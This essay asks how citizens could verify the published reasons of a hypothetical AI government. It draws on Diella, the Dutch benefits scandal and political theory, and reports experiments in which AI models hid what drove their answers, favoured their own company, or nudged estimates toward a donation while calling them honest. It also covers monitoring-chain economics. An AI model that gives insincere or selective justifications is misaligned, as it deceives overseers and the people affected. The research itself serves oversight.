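# Institutional designs for verifying an AI government's justifications

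## Why an AI government's reasons would need independent checking

An AI government is one or more AI systems that make binding public decisions rather than advise officials. It might refuse a building permit, set a tax rate or award a contract, and the decision would take effect without a human official approving it. No such government exists. Public bodies do use AI, for example to select benefit claims for inspection or to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, but a caseworker or judge still signs the decision and can, at least formally, decide otherwise.

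Democratic governments normally publish justifications for their decisions, setting out the facts, forecasts, inferences, legal authority and weighing of values behind them. Courts review these justifications, and journalists and opposition parties look for flaws in them. This scrutiny depends on someone outside the government being able to tell a good reason from a bad one. That ability is doubtful if an AI government is more capable than its citizens, because a fluent but false justification might look to them exactly like a sound one. Citizens would need a verifier, meaning a person, body or AI system that decides on their behalf whether a justification holds, and grounds for believing that verifier.

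### How far real cases have gone

Albania has come closest, in name, to having an AI government. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented a new cabinet with Diella, a computer-generated woman, as minister for artificial intelligence. Diella's job was to oversee public procurement, according to EUISS (2025), the European Union's institute for security studies. IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* reports that Rama promised that decisions on public tenders would gradually pass to Diella and that this would end the opportunities for bribery. The opposition suspected that the government would use Diella to hide corruption, though it did not explain how. It boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament, according to Fortune (2025).

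The legal position was more modest than the announcement. A decree of 19 September 2025, quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual Ministry". Five months later, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) described Diella as technically still a chatbot. An IT expert whom Shehu interviewed knew of no public evidence that it had begun making decisions autonomously.

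That had not changed by late 2026. In November, Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement and said that work on its electronic system was about to start. *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the government's own account of the event from its Media and Information Agency, says that the government is preparing Diella to help with every stage, including technical specifications and bid evaluation, but that decision-making "will remain human". The record claimed in Diella's video message for the occasion, fourteen months after its appointment, was help-desk work, with more than 3 million citizen interactions and help in issuing over 160,000 documents on e-Albania, the state's online portal, according to JavaNews.al's *Më pak burokraci* (2026).

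In December 2025 a special anti-corruption court ordered house arrest and other measures against senior officials at the agency that runs Diella. Shehu reports that the suspicions concern tenders for digital infrastructure and services. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) found the agency still under investigation for alleged bid-rigging on Diella's first anniversary. Nobody has reported a corrupt decision by Diella, which has not made any decisions. But the people who build and maintain an AI decision-maker can manipulate it, and citizens would learn very little about those people from a published rationale for a contract.

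Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents for childcare-benefit fraud and demanded repayments that ruined many of them. From 2013 it used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications its staff should examine, and one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's 2021 investigation *Xenophobic Machines* found that the official who reviewed a flagged file received no information about why the model had given it a high score. The official therefore could not have told a parent why the family had been selected. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

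The algorithm was only partly to blame. The authority demanded back a whole year's allowance over small errors because of how officials read the law, and the country's highest administrative court accepted that reading until 2019. So the case supports the narrower claims that a state can lose the ability to defend an algorithm's reasoning long before the algorithm is cleverer than its officials, and that a respected court can keep approving the results for years.

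### Why democracies demand reasons

Political philosophers offer several arguments for requiring a government to give reasons even when its decisions are good. One appeals to the principle of publicity, which requires an authority to give reasons that connect its decision to the law and the facts of the case, and to make those reasons accessible to the people affected. Thomas Christiano grounds the principle in equality. People disagree about what justice requires, make mistakes, and misread the interests of others in their own favour. They therefore have an interest in being able to see that institutions treat them as equals, as well as in being treated that way.

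Under John Rawls's idea of public reason, political power is legitimate only when those who hold it can justify its use on terms that all reasonable citizens could accept. Citizens can hardly accept terms they cannot assess. David Estlund also warns against what he calls the expert/boss fallacy, which is to infer from someone's greater knowledge that they may give orders. For example, a doctor who knows more about a patient's liver than the patient does still needs the patient's consent to operate.

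In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher applied these concerns to "algocracy", or rule by algorithm. He argued that a legitimate public procedure must let people take part in it and understand it, even if a procedure that shut them out would produce better results. Heavy reliance on algorithms that people cannot follow prevents this, he argued, so rule by such algorithms lacks legitimacy. Danaher considered two remedies, resisting the algorithms and accommodating them (with tools that make them easier to understand, for instance), and doubted that either would work without sacrificing other things people value.

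One reply is that opacity is not wrong in itself. People already live under tax codes and interest-rate decisions that few of them could explain. On this view, opacity matters only when it causes someone to violate a right or duty. When a decision is opaque, a claimant with a right of appeal cannot use it because they don't know what to contest, and an agency cannot tell whether it is meeting its duty to treat like cases alike. Rost (2026) accepts a version of this reply in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, arguing that inaccessible reasoning undermines legitimacy when it prevents citizens from assessing whether decisions are morally acceptable.

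The two sides disagree about whether a good verifier would be enough. If the reply is right, a verifier that reliably caught violated rights and neglected duties would solve the problem, and most citizens could leave the checking to it. If Danaher is right, it would solve only part of the problem, because most citizens would still neither take part in the government's decisions nor understand them. The reply seems more convincing for a refused building permit, but Danaher's worry is harder to dismiss for a decision to go to war or to ration medical care. Both positions still require checking, because someone has to be able to see the government's reasons before anyone can find a violation in them.

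### Rost's six dimensions

Tony Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, asks what happens to these theories when the governor is far more capable than the governed. Rost claims that they all rest on an assumption nobody had needed to state, *cognitive comparability*, which means that those who govern and those who are governed have a roughly similar mental make-up. The work is political theory and includes no experiments. Rost collects six conditions that a governing body should meet, applies each to an existing institution where the gap in ability is real but limited, and then applies all six to an imagined AI authority.

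That imagined authority is a favourable case. It is substantially better than any human or human institution at most tasks of government, but a constitution limits it to a set domain, such as verifying compliance with treaties. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve it and must renew its mandate periodically. Rost also assumes that it at least tries to do its job.

| Dimension | What it asks | Existing case | Rost's verdict on the AI authority |
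|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does it have a right to rule that citizens could accept? | Risk-scoring software in criminal sentencing | Structural failure; needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can others see its reasons, make it answer for them and impose consequences? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators and emergency powers | Depends on technical progress, though disputable |
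| Non-domination | Can the governed contest and control its power? | The European Commission | Structural failure; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | National parliaments' "yellow card" against EU bills | Structural failure; better design may help |
| Resilience | Does the wider system survive if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure; better design may help |

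Rost calls a failure structural if it persists however engineers build the system. Subsidiarity fails because legislatures that see the AI authority do well will give it more domains, each time by a proper vote, and a crisis will tempt everyone to let it exceed its mandate. Resilience fails because a single authority is a single point of failure. Rost suggests that several AI systems checking one another might fix this, but leaves that design to be discussed separately.

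The failure of non-domination is harder to fix. Philip Pettit, whose theory Rost uses here, holds that people are unfree whenever someone has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them, even if the holder is kind and never uses it. Tightening oversight or replacing officials, the usual remedies, won't remove that capacity when it comes from a gap in ability rather than from an office.

In Rost's view, legitimacy fails on the public-reason test. What follows depends on distinguishing *opacity*, reasoning that people cannot see with present tools, from *incomprehensibility*, reasoning that people could not follow even if they saw all of it. Rost illustrates opacity with *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial program called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they received written warnings about its limits. COMPAS was a simple statistical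 model, but its developer treated its workings as a trade secret, and the court could not compel disclosure. Although the court settled for warnings, better tools or laws could in principle cure this kind of opacity, but they would not make incomprehensible reasoning any easier to follow.

A justification does not have to retrace how the system reached its decision. A system might find a flood-defence plan by a search that nobody could reconstruct and still defend it with rainfall records and cost estimates that engineers can check one at a time. Rost is therefore too quick to expect that a superintelligent authority would normally be incomprehensible because its advantage would lie in mental operations that people cannot perform. Rost concedes that if the obstacle turns out to be mere opacity, technical progress could resolve the failure of legitimacy. How much of an official justification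 people can check is therefore an open question.

### When the usual checks fail together

The finding most relevant to verification concerns accountability, which is not among the four structural failures. Rost borrows a division of accountability into three parts. Transparency lets outsiders see what an institution does and why, answerability obliges it to defend its decisions before a forum, and sanction penalizes it for poor performance. In human institutions, one part can compensate for weakness in another. For example, a central bank may disclose little of its reasoning and still have to testify before a legislative committee, and its governor may still lose the post.

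Central bank accountability works because legislators, with economists on their staff, can check for themselves whether the bank has met its inflation target. If they could not check an AI government's performance in the same way, readers would be unable to evaluate its published reasoning, and the committee would be unable to evaluate its testimony. The committee would also not know when to impose sanctions, the system might find ways around them, and there would be no governor to dismiss. Published reasoning, testimony and sanctions would fail together because each relies on the overseers' ability to judge performance independently. Rost classes accountability as a problem that technical progress might solve, but admits that this label may understate the joint failure.

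If that is right, new disclosure rules, extra hearings and heavier penalties would add little protection against an AI government, because they all depend on the same missing ability.

People can judge an authority by its results instead of its reasons when the gap in ability between it and its overseers is small enough, as with central banks and public health authorities today. Joseph Raz's theory of authority gives this approach some support, because it holds that people may properly follow an authority that helps them do what they already have reason to do, whether or not they can reconstruct its thinking. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy for an AI government, but finds that it fails when the gap in ability is large. The system's actions then change the world so much that nobody can say what would have happened without them. The system can also foresee and shape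 the measures by which people will judge it, and its overseers would need the abilities they lack to know whether those measures capture what people value.

Rost also addresses the charge of circularity, which is that anyone who defines an authority as beyond human understanding and then tests it against theories that require understanding will get a negative answer. Rost responds that the six tests are not rigged, because they give varied results for existing institutions. This answers only half of the charge, since the verdict on legitimacy still follows closely from the assumption of incomprehensibility. The argument about accountability is stronger because it depends only on overseers being unable to judge performance for themselves, and the Dutch officials with their unexplained risk scores were already in that position.

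### Four arrangements and two tests

There are four main candidates for restoring an independent judgment of an AI government's reasons.

- **Expert audit bodies** would employ specialists, with legal powers to demand records, to examine justifications and report on them.
- **AI critics** are AI systems whose assigned task is to find and argue the flaws in an official justification.
- **Citizen assemblies** bring together people chosen by lottery, who hear evidence, deliberate and give a verdict; a jury is a small assembly that decides a single case.
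- **Random spot checks** subject a decision, or one step in a justification, to a thorough review after chance has picked it out.

Each design for verifying an AI government's justifications moves citizens' trust from the government to somebody or something else, which may need verifying too. An audit body can be lazy, mistaken or bribed. A second body could watch the first, but then someone has to watch the second, and so on without end. This is the regress of trust, and a design is adequate only if it gives citizens some reason to stop at one verifier without demanding another.

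The other test concerns the AI systems, both those that govern and those that help with the checking. They might collude to pass justifications that they should reject. They might also make the same mistakes without colluding, because developers trained them on similar data with similar methods and left them with the same blind spots. A citizen who saw five AI systems approve a decision could not tell from their agreement alone whether the five checks were independent.

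## What can be checked in an official justification

A single official justification usually mixes several kinds of claim, and each kind needs different evidence. Suppose an AI government moves €40 million from flood defences in one town, Carrow, to flood defences in another, Denmouth. The budget is fixed, so Carrow loses what Denmouth gains. The same government also decides 200,000 benefit claims a year. The flood decision is large, rare and hard to reverse, while each benefit decision is small and resembles thousands of others. The published rationale for the flood decision might read:

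> Denmouth has 6,200 homes on its flood plain and Carrow has 2,900. In any year the river has a 2% chance of overtopping the existing wall in Denmouth and a 1% chance in Carrow. New defences would therefore spare an average of 124 homes a year in Denmouth, against 29 in Carrow. The Flood Defence Act lets the government move money between projects in the same budget. The previous government promised Carrow its wall four years ago, but protecting more homes matters more than keeping that promise.

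| Part | Where it appears in the rationale | What would count as checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual premises | The number of homes; the earlier promise | Comparing them with records |
| Forecasts | The yearly chances of overtopping | Comparing them with later river levels |
| Inferences | The step from homes and chances to 124 and 29 | Redoing each step and looking for missing premises |
| Legal authority | The power to move the money | Reading the Act and its conditions |
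| Weighing of values | More homes against a broken promise | No expert answer exists; a verifier can ask whether the weighting is stated, lawful and consistent |

The factual premises of a justification are the easiest part to check, provided that someone other than the AI government keeps the records. If the government also keeps the property register, comparing its claim with the register shows only whether the claim matches the government's own records, so somebody has to count the houses in Denmouth in person.

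Forecasts take longer to check. The wall in Denmouth would have about an 82% chance of holding for ten years if the yearly risk were 2%, and about a 90% chance if it were 1%, so ten years without a flood would do little to show which figure is right. A verifier would do better to pool forecasts. If the government gives each of 500 stretches of river a 2% yearly chance of overflowing, about ten should overflow in an average year, and an average of five would suggest that it overstates the risk. Even then the verifier needs many years of data, because one wet winter can flood a lot of rivers at once. Forecasts about benefit claimants can be checked sooner. The verifier can compare a forecast that a claimant will be fit for work within six months with a medical examination six months later, and the government makes thousands of such forecasts.

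The arithmetic in the flood rationale is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. It assumes that an overtopped wall floods every home on the plain, and that €40 million buys complete protection in either town. If the money would finish the wall in Carrow but pay for only half of one in Denmouth, it might protect nobody in Denmouth. A careful reader could spot that gap without knowing any hydrology. A real rationale could run to thousands of steps, and a verifier might then check only a sample of the steps.

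Checking legal authority partly means reading the mandate, but mandates contain disputed words. In *Justifiability and AI* (2026), Babic, Cohen and Savulescu imagine a judge deciding whether "navigable waters" in the US Clean Water Act include wetlands. The judge can consider whether wetlands connect to rivers and what the drafters intended. Such evidence makes one reading more persuasive than another, though it may not settle the matter.

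No record or later outcome could show that 95 extra homes outweigh a broken promise. Babic and colleagues argue that opinion surveys can't settle the question either. They criticise the Moral Machine project, which asked people whom a self-driving car should save and drew moral conclusions from the most common answers. They note that widespread support for slavery did not make it right. A democracy can still vote on which weighting the government will use, without treating the result as proof that the weighting is correct.

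A verifier can then check whether the government sticks to that weighting. Babic and colleagues give the example of a health service that treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak, notices a racial imbalance among those treated, and switches to treating the poorest. The final totals may look balanced, but the service needs a separate reason for the switch. A premise that looks factual can also contain a value judgment. The flood rationale is based on the number of homes, but it could have been based on the number of residents or the value of property, and using property value would favour the richer town.

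### Sound reasons and sincere reasons

A justification is *sound* if its facts are true, its forecasts are well supported, its conclusion follows, the law permits the decision, and the weighing of values is one the government may adopt. It is *sincere* if the stated reasons are the ones that produced the decision. AI researchers call this second property faithfulness, and it implies nothing about whether an AI system has feelings.

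A justification can be sound or sincere without being both. If the AI government relied on an old map that shows 6,200 homes where only 4,000 stand, its rationale is sincere but unsound. If the map is right and the gap in the inference has been closed, but the government chose Denmouth because the data centre it runs on is there, the rationale is sound but insincere. That rationale would pass every check in the table, because the checks all test soundness.

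### The argument that true causes do not matter

Babic and colleagues think people affected by an algorithm need sound reasons for its decisions but don't need to know what actually caused them. They use a distinction from the philosophy of action between *motivating reasons*, which move someone to act, and *normative reasons*, which count in favour of the act. Their example is a man who gives blood because he wants a free test for an infection. That motive explains the donation but does not justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting patients at risk.

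They first argue that the usual tools for explaining algorithms don't reveal true causes anyway. One of these tools, LIME, fits a simple formula that gives the same answer as a complicated system in a single case, such as a refused loan. The applicant then hears, for example, that a higher income would have secured the loan. But the formula matches the system only near that applicant's case, as a straight line matches a curve only near one point, so the next applicant gets a different formula.

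They next claim that trust does not depend on understanding. Nobody fully knows how paracetamol relieves pain, but doctors and patients trust it because they trust the trials and regulators behind it. Understanding can even destroy trust. If a fully transparent formula for allocating donated organs penalised people who drive red sports cars, nobody who read it would accept it.

The comparison with courts matters most for an AI government. An appeal judge reviews the reasons in the trial judge's opinion and does not investigate the trial judge's motives, which might include sympathy for the police from having been a prosecutor. In *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, Slosser and Olsen (2025) make a similar argument about public administration, that the law requires the institution's justifying reasons and an official's private motives are irrelevant. They are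 responding to Sarid and Ben-Zvi, who hold that administrative law is concerned with the factors the decision-maker "actually considered".

Checking whether a justification is sound is enough when the facts, the law and the agreed values point to one answer. If the money should not go to Denmouth, any rationale for sending it there must contain a false figure, a bad inference, a misread law or an impermissible weighting. A competent verifier can look for the mistake without knowing how the system works internally.

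Babic and colleagues qualify their argument in a footnote, where they accept that evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeal judge. They also think people should generally write the justifications, because machines are better at retrieving facts than at judging between competing values. An AI government that wrote its own justifications would therefore go further than they recommend.

### Selective justification

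Bribery is an important exception because a bribed judge can still write a good opinion. In a close case, the judge can rule for whoever paid and give reasons that any appeal court would accept, but the bribe still matters because it decided which of two defensible rulings the parties got.

An AI government would have the same freedom whenever more than one option was defensible. *Selective justification* means choosing the option that serves an undisclosed aim from among several that all have sound justifications. Suppose the government makes 40 flood-defence decisions, each a choice among several defensible towns, and a fifth of the candidate towns have government data centres. A system that ignored data centres would choose about eight towns that have them. If the government chose 20, the probability of getting at least that many by chance would be about 1 in 46,000. Each of the 40 rationales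 could still pass every check. To see the pattern, a verifier would also need a list of the defensible towns that the government turned down, which an ordinary rationale leaves out.

Options of this kind are common in automated decisions. Two models can be equally accurate overall but give opposite answers about the same person, which *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) calls predictive multiplicity. Whoever chooses between them could pick the one that favours a particular group of claimants and truthfully defend the choice by citing its accuracy.

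Experiments with current AI models show something close to selective justification in individual decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, university admissions and loans, submitting each application in two versions that differed in one detail. On 2,500 invented loan applications, a sentence saying the applicant belonged to a minority religion made Claude Sonnet 4 approve 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision flipped, the model cited religion in its stated reasoning in only 12.4% of responses. In one pair, it gave two arguments, either of which a loan officer might accept. It refused one version, treating the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, and approved the other, treating the same ratio as outweighed by good credit.

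Such a bias is easier to notice across many decisions. Suppose that 20,000 of the 200,000 benefit claims are close enough to go either way, and that the system approves about half of them. Between two groups of 10,000 claimants, a gap of 3.7 points would be about five times the typical chance variation. Between two groups of 100, the same gap couldn't be distinguished from chance. Real groups also differ in other ways, so a verifier would want to resubmit the same claim with one detail changed, as Arcuschin's team did. That is easy with software but nearly impossible with a human caseworker, who would remember the file. For a single flood decision, a verifier has no series of past cases to check for a pattern.

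Selective citation is harder to catch. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, had users ask for research relevant to leaving an interesting job for a better-paid but duller one, and varied only the companies involved. Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, sometimes cited a study of how employees can make dull jobs more meaningful. It did so in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. It also described the study as somewhat more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic. About 55% of the answers about an Anthropic offer mentioned a possible conflict of interest. The study is real and relevant, so a fact-checker looking at one answer would find nothing wrong with citing it.

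Another of their experiments suggests a remedy, which is to make the government publish its criteria before it knows which towns they would favour. It would then have less room to steer the result. In the experiment, they asked GPT-5.5 to choose at random between two leisure activities, and its choices closely followed the preferences it had stated elsewhere (a correlation of 0.82). Giving it a precise clock, which can serve as a source of random numbers, lowered the correlation only to 0.53, because the model often decided how to interpret the number after seeing it. A coin-flip tool lowered it to 0.14, probably because heads has an obvious default meaning.

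An AI government could also draw lots among the defensible options. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) reports a proposal by Creel and Hellman that decision-makers choose at random among equally good models. A lottery would take the final choice away from the system, but whoever drew up the list could still bias the result by choosing which options to include.

### How often stated reasons match the real ones

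AI systems do not reliably disclose what drives their answers. In the most common test, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user favours answer C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its stated reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

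*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint over 41,832 runs. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but in only 28.6% of the answers they gave the user. An official rationale corresponds to the answer, so citizens would be reading the text that is less likely to acknowledge what influenced the decision. The exact percentages depend on how cases are classified, and Young found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

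Hint tests have other weaknesses. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), an AI monitor that read the reasoning correctly judged, in all 22 test cases, whether a misleading endorsement by a "Stanford professor" had changed the answer. But a rule based only on the final answer did just as well, so the monitor's score was little evidence about the reasoning. Newer models also tend to ignore planted hints, which leaves no effect to measure.

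Betley and colleagues avoided that last problem by appealing to the models' own values. They asked for estimates that are hard to look up, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold or, in other runs, below it. A model unaffected by this would give an estimate that triggered the donation half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%. The Claude models often adjusted their figures until they crossed the threshold, while repeatedly describing the estimate as honest in their reasoning. Gemini and the Chinese Qwen models more often said openly that they were aiming for the donation.

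The giraffe question is artificial, and the team developed most of its tasks on Claude models, which probably makes Claude look worse in comparison. The bias towards a model's own company was also usually small. Most important for verification, the bias appears only in the distribution of many answers, so the researchers could not identify any particular estimate as biased.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models descriptions of patients, employees and moral dilemmas, and collected an answer and an explanation for each. Other AI models then predicted the answer to a slightly different case, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation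 delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions were right 80% of the time without explanations and 85% with them, the score would be 25%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. The models' own explanations also helped more than those other models wrote for the same answers, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that outsiders lack. However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. But it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

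It is unclear whether more capable systems will explain their decisions more accurately. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models which edits to a text would change their verdict on it, and found that each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that worked. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved with size in two families of open models, but found no clear trend among the leading commercial ones. Task difficulty may help more than model size. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) found across eleven models that written reasoning stays informative when a model needs to write it out to reach the answer, though this might not hold if training rewards the model for evading a monitor.

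An AI government's stated reasons would therefore be useful evidence about how it decides, and they could tell a claimant something about what would have changed the result. But they would be weak evidence that no other aim influenced the decision.

### The price of acting only on reasons people can follow

Forbidding the government to act on anything that people cannot follow would prevent some good decisions. A system might predict which benefit claims are fraudulent from hundreds of weak signals, and there may be no short argument that captures them. Babic and colleagues favour simple models where these work, but note that a simple model as accurate as the complex one can be hard to find and may not exist. If limiting the system to a few stated criteria lowered its accuracy from 95% to 93%, it would make 4,000 more wrong decisions a year on 200,000 claims.

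Experiments on school mathematics have measured this kind of loss, known as the *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that in 2024 Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to give solutions that were both correct and easy for a weaker model to check. It reached 60% accuracy, while a model trained only to be correct reached 80%. In Kim and Lee's own experiment, which used small models and a different set of problems, the accuracies were 22.3% and 57.0%. They warn that part of the gap may exist simply because the models wrote their checkable solutions without first working the problem out.

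One approach uses one model to solve the problem and a separate "translator" to rewrite the solution in a form that a weaker model can check. During training, the translator also generated arguments for wrong answers so that the checker learned to reject them. Accuracy stayed at 56.9%, almost as high as the solver's accuracy alone. But the training relied on an answer key, which school mathematics has and a flood budget doesn't, and nobody tested whether human readers found the translations easier to check.

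A government could copy this arrangement by letting one system decide and another write the rationale. It would keep most of its accuracy and would have to drop a decision only when the second system could find no argument that people could check. The published reasons would then be written to support a conclusion already reached, which makes selective justification possible. That may be tolerable for benefit claims, where a verifier could find a hidden pattern across 200,000 decisions a year. A single flood decision offers no such chance, so the case is stronger for making the government commit, before it compares the towns, to criteria that people can follow, even if it sometimes chooses a worse place for the wall as a result.

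## Who verifies the verifiers

Making an AI government commit to its criteria in advance helps only if a reliable verifier confirms that it did so and then followed them. Someone must also check that verifier, which starts the regress of trust. The chain of verifiers must continue forever, loop back on itself, or end with someone citizens accept for a reason other than another verifier's word.

Economists have mostly studied the regress as a problem of motive, asking why a verifier would do the work and report the result honestly. Philosophers have studied it as a problem of knowledge, because a layperson might not be able to tell which verifiers are competent even if all of them were honest.

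### Hurwicz and the guardians

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that husbands set over their wives. About five centuries earlier, a character in Plato's *Republic* had called it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. The economist Leonid Hurwicz contrasted the two views in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He wanted to explain why people enforce many rules tolerably well, even though enforcement seems to require an infinite number of guards if every guard needs another.

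Some rules need no guard. For example, spikes at a car park exit slash the tyres of anyone who drives out the wrong way. Other rules hold because of people whom Hurwicz called *intervenors*. Their ethical standards rule out corruption, and they have enough power or standing to restrain the officials below them. He believed such people existed but were rare, and gave honest judges as an example.

Hurwicz also thought that self-interest could end the regress without any intervenors. Elected supervisors have a reason to stop inspectors from taking bribes, because voters can remove supervisors who tolerate bribery. Ambition can give unelected officials a similar reason. Hurwicz described an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials arranged a sting. The arrests advanced those officials' careers.

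Elections offer less help against an AI government because voters can only punish what they recognise, and they may recognise corruption but never a bad justification. They could still vote on results, such as a flooded town, but by then the money would be spent and the government could plausibly blame bad luck.

Hurwicz's last suggestion was to arrange the guards in a circle, with guard 1 watching the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watching guard 1, and guard 3 watching guard 2. He said that this works if watching produces truthful behaviour, but did not show that it would. Levine and Modica (2016), in *Peer discipline and incentives within groups*, worked out conditions under which it does. In their model, each member of a group audits a neighbour, first on whether the neighbour did an agreed task and in later rounds on whether the neighbour carried out the previous audit. Members do the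 audits because a further round may expose them if they don't. Suppose that auditing is a tenth as burdensome as being punished, and that skipping an audit raises the chance of a bad report by 50 percentage points. Members will then audit only if the probability of a further round is at least 20%. There can therefore be few rounds, as long as members never know that the current one is the last.

The circle enforces whatever its members agreed at the start, so verifiers who had agreed to pass every justification could use it to punish a member who objected. Levine and Modica designed their model to explain how collusive groups, such as criminal gangs, keep their own members in line.

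### Strulovici's monitoring chain

Replacing the circle with a line of new monitors, each checking the one before, removes the risk that monitors control their own overseers. Strulovici (2021) proved in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* that bribery between neighbouring monitors can still make this arrangement fail.

1. An agent decides whether to commit an offence. For an AI government, this could be publishing a justification it knows to be bad.
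2. The first monitor either investigates, at a cost *c*, or shirks. If the agent is guilty, an investigation finds proof with probability λ. The monitor then announces either guilt or that it found nothing, and it can accuse the agent without any proof.
3. An announcement of "nothing found" ends the matter. An accusation brings in a second monitor, who chooses whether to investigate if the first one had proof. If the second monitor accuses the first of lying, a third investigates the second, and so on.
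4. A monitor who finds proof against its predecessor can offer to hide it for a payment.

Monitor *n* receives a reward Rₙ for an accusation. If the next monitor then accuses it, it pays a fine Pₙ. Bribery fails only when publishing the proof leaves the two neighbours at least as well off, taken together, as hiding it would. This requires

Rₙ ≥ Pₙ₋₁ + αₙ₊₁Pₙ

where αₙ₊₁ is the probability that the next monitor will wrongly accuse monitor *n*. Suppose that the guilty predecessor faces a fine of €30,000, and that the monitor who caught it has a 10% risk of a wrongful €40,000 fine. The reward must then be at least €34,000. If it were only €20,000, publishing would be worth €16,000 to the monitor after allowing for that risk, and any bribe between €16,000 and €30,000 would suit both of them.

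High rewards also tempt monitors to make accusations without investigating. The fine for a false accusation must exceed the reward for making one, because some false accusers escape punishment. But the next monitor's reward must be at least as large as that fine, or the false accuser will bribe it to stay silent. Each monitor's reward must therefore be larger than the previous monitor's.

Suppose the largest reward anyone can pay is €100,000, and an investigation costs €10,000 and succeeds half the time. A monitor has a reason to investigate only if its successor will investigate at least a tenth of the time, because otherwise the expected fine for not investigating is less than the €10,000 saved. Half of the successor's investigations fail, so a false accuser escapes at least 5% of the time (half of a tenth). The fine must therefore be about 5% higher than the reward, and the next reward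 must match that fine. If the first reward is €10,000, the least that would cover an investigation, the required reward is about €16,700 after 10 links and €46,600 after 30, and it passes €100,000 at the 45th link.

Nobody can pay the 45th monitor enough, so its verdict won't depend on the truth. The 44th monitor then gains nothing by being truthful, which removes the 43rd monitor's reason too, and the reasoning runs all the way back to the first. Strulovici proved the general result: if rewards have any upper limit and detection is less than certain, no monitor investigates truthfully in any equilibrium without collusion. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone.)

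The theorem is about idealised agents. Human auditors would hardly reason backwards through 45 investigations that will probably never happen, and audits sometimes uncover fraud. Hurwicz's observation that people enforce many rules suggests that at least one of the model's assumptions often fails in practice. Strulovici similarly concludes that institutions need some people who behave ethically.

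The basic model also leaves out monitors who wrongly report that all is well, which is the failure that matters most here. Strulovici sketches an extension in which silent monitors can be investigated too. In that extension, the result holds if the probability of catching a false accusation and the probability of catching a neglected or bribed investigation add up to less than one, so it does not cover verifiers who are good at detecting both.

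### Evidence that anyone can recheck

The chain fails partly because each monitor investigates what the previous monitor did. Citizens could instead have a series of verifiers all examine the original justification. *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* (Strulovici, 2020) showed that this can work with entirely self-interested verifiers if the evidence doesn't run out.

A doping test shows what happens when checking uses up the evidence. An athlete gives two blood samples, and each can be tested only once. The laboratory with the second sample can report anything, because nobody will be able to contradict it. Its report is therefore no evidence of whether the first laboratory was truthful, so the authorities cannot use it to reward or punish the first laboratory, which can also report anything. Even with 1,000 samples, the laboratory with the last one could report anything, and so,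 by the same reasoning, could every laboratory before it.

Unlike some other evidence, a mathematical proof remains available however many people have read it, so a later reader can always contradict a verifier who misreports it. Strulovici shows that a suitable payment scheme then makes honest work worthwhile. The scheme rewards verifiers when later findings support their reports and punishes them otherwise, with amounts that depend on how surprising each report was at the time.

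For an AI government, this is an argument for preserving evidence. Anyone can recount the homes in Denmouth next year, but nobody can re-examine a benefit claimant as she was on the day of the decision. A verifier can rerun a stored copy of the decision-making system on the same file if the government has not overwritten the copy. But rechecking cannot correct evidence that was false from the start. Strulovici's example is a fabricated video, which looks the same to the hundredth investigator as to the first. This is another reason for someone other than the government to keep the records.

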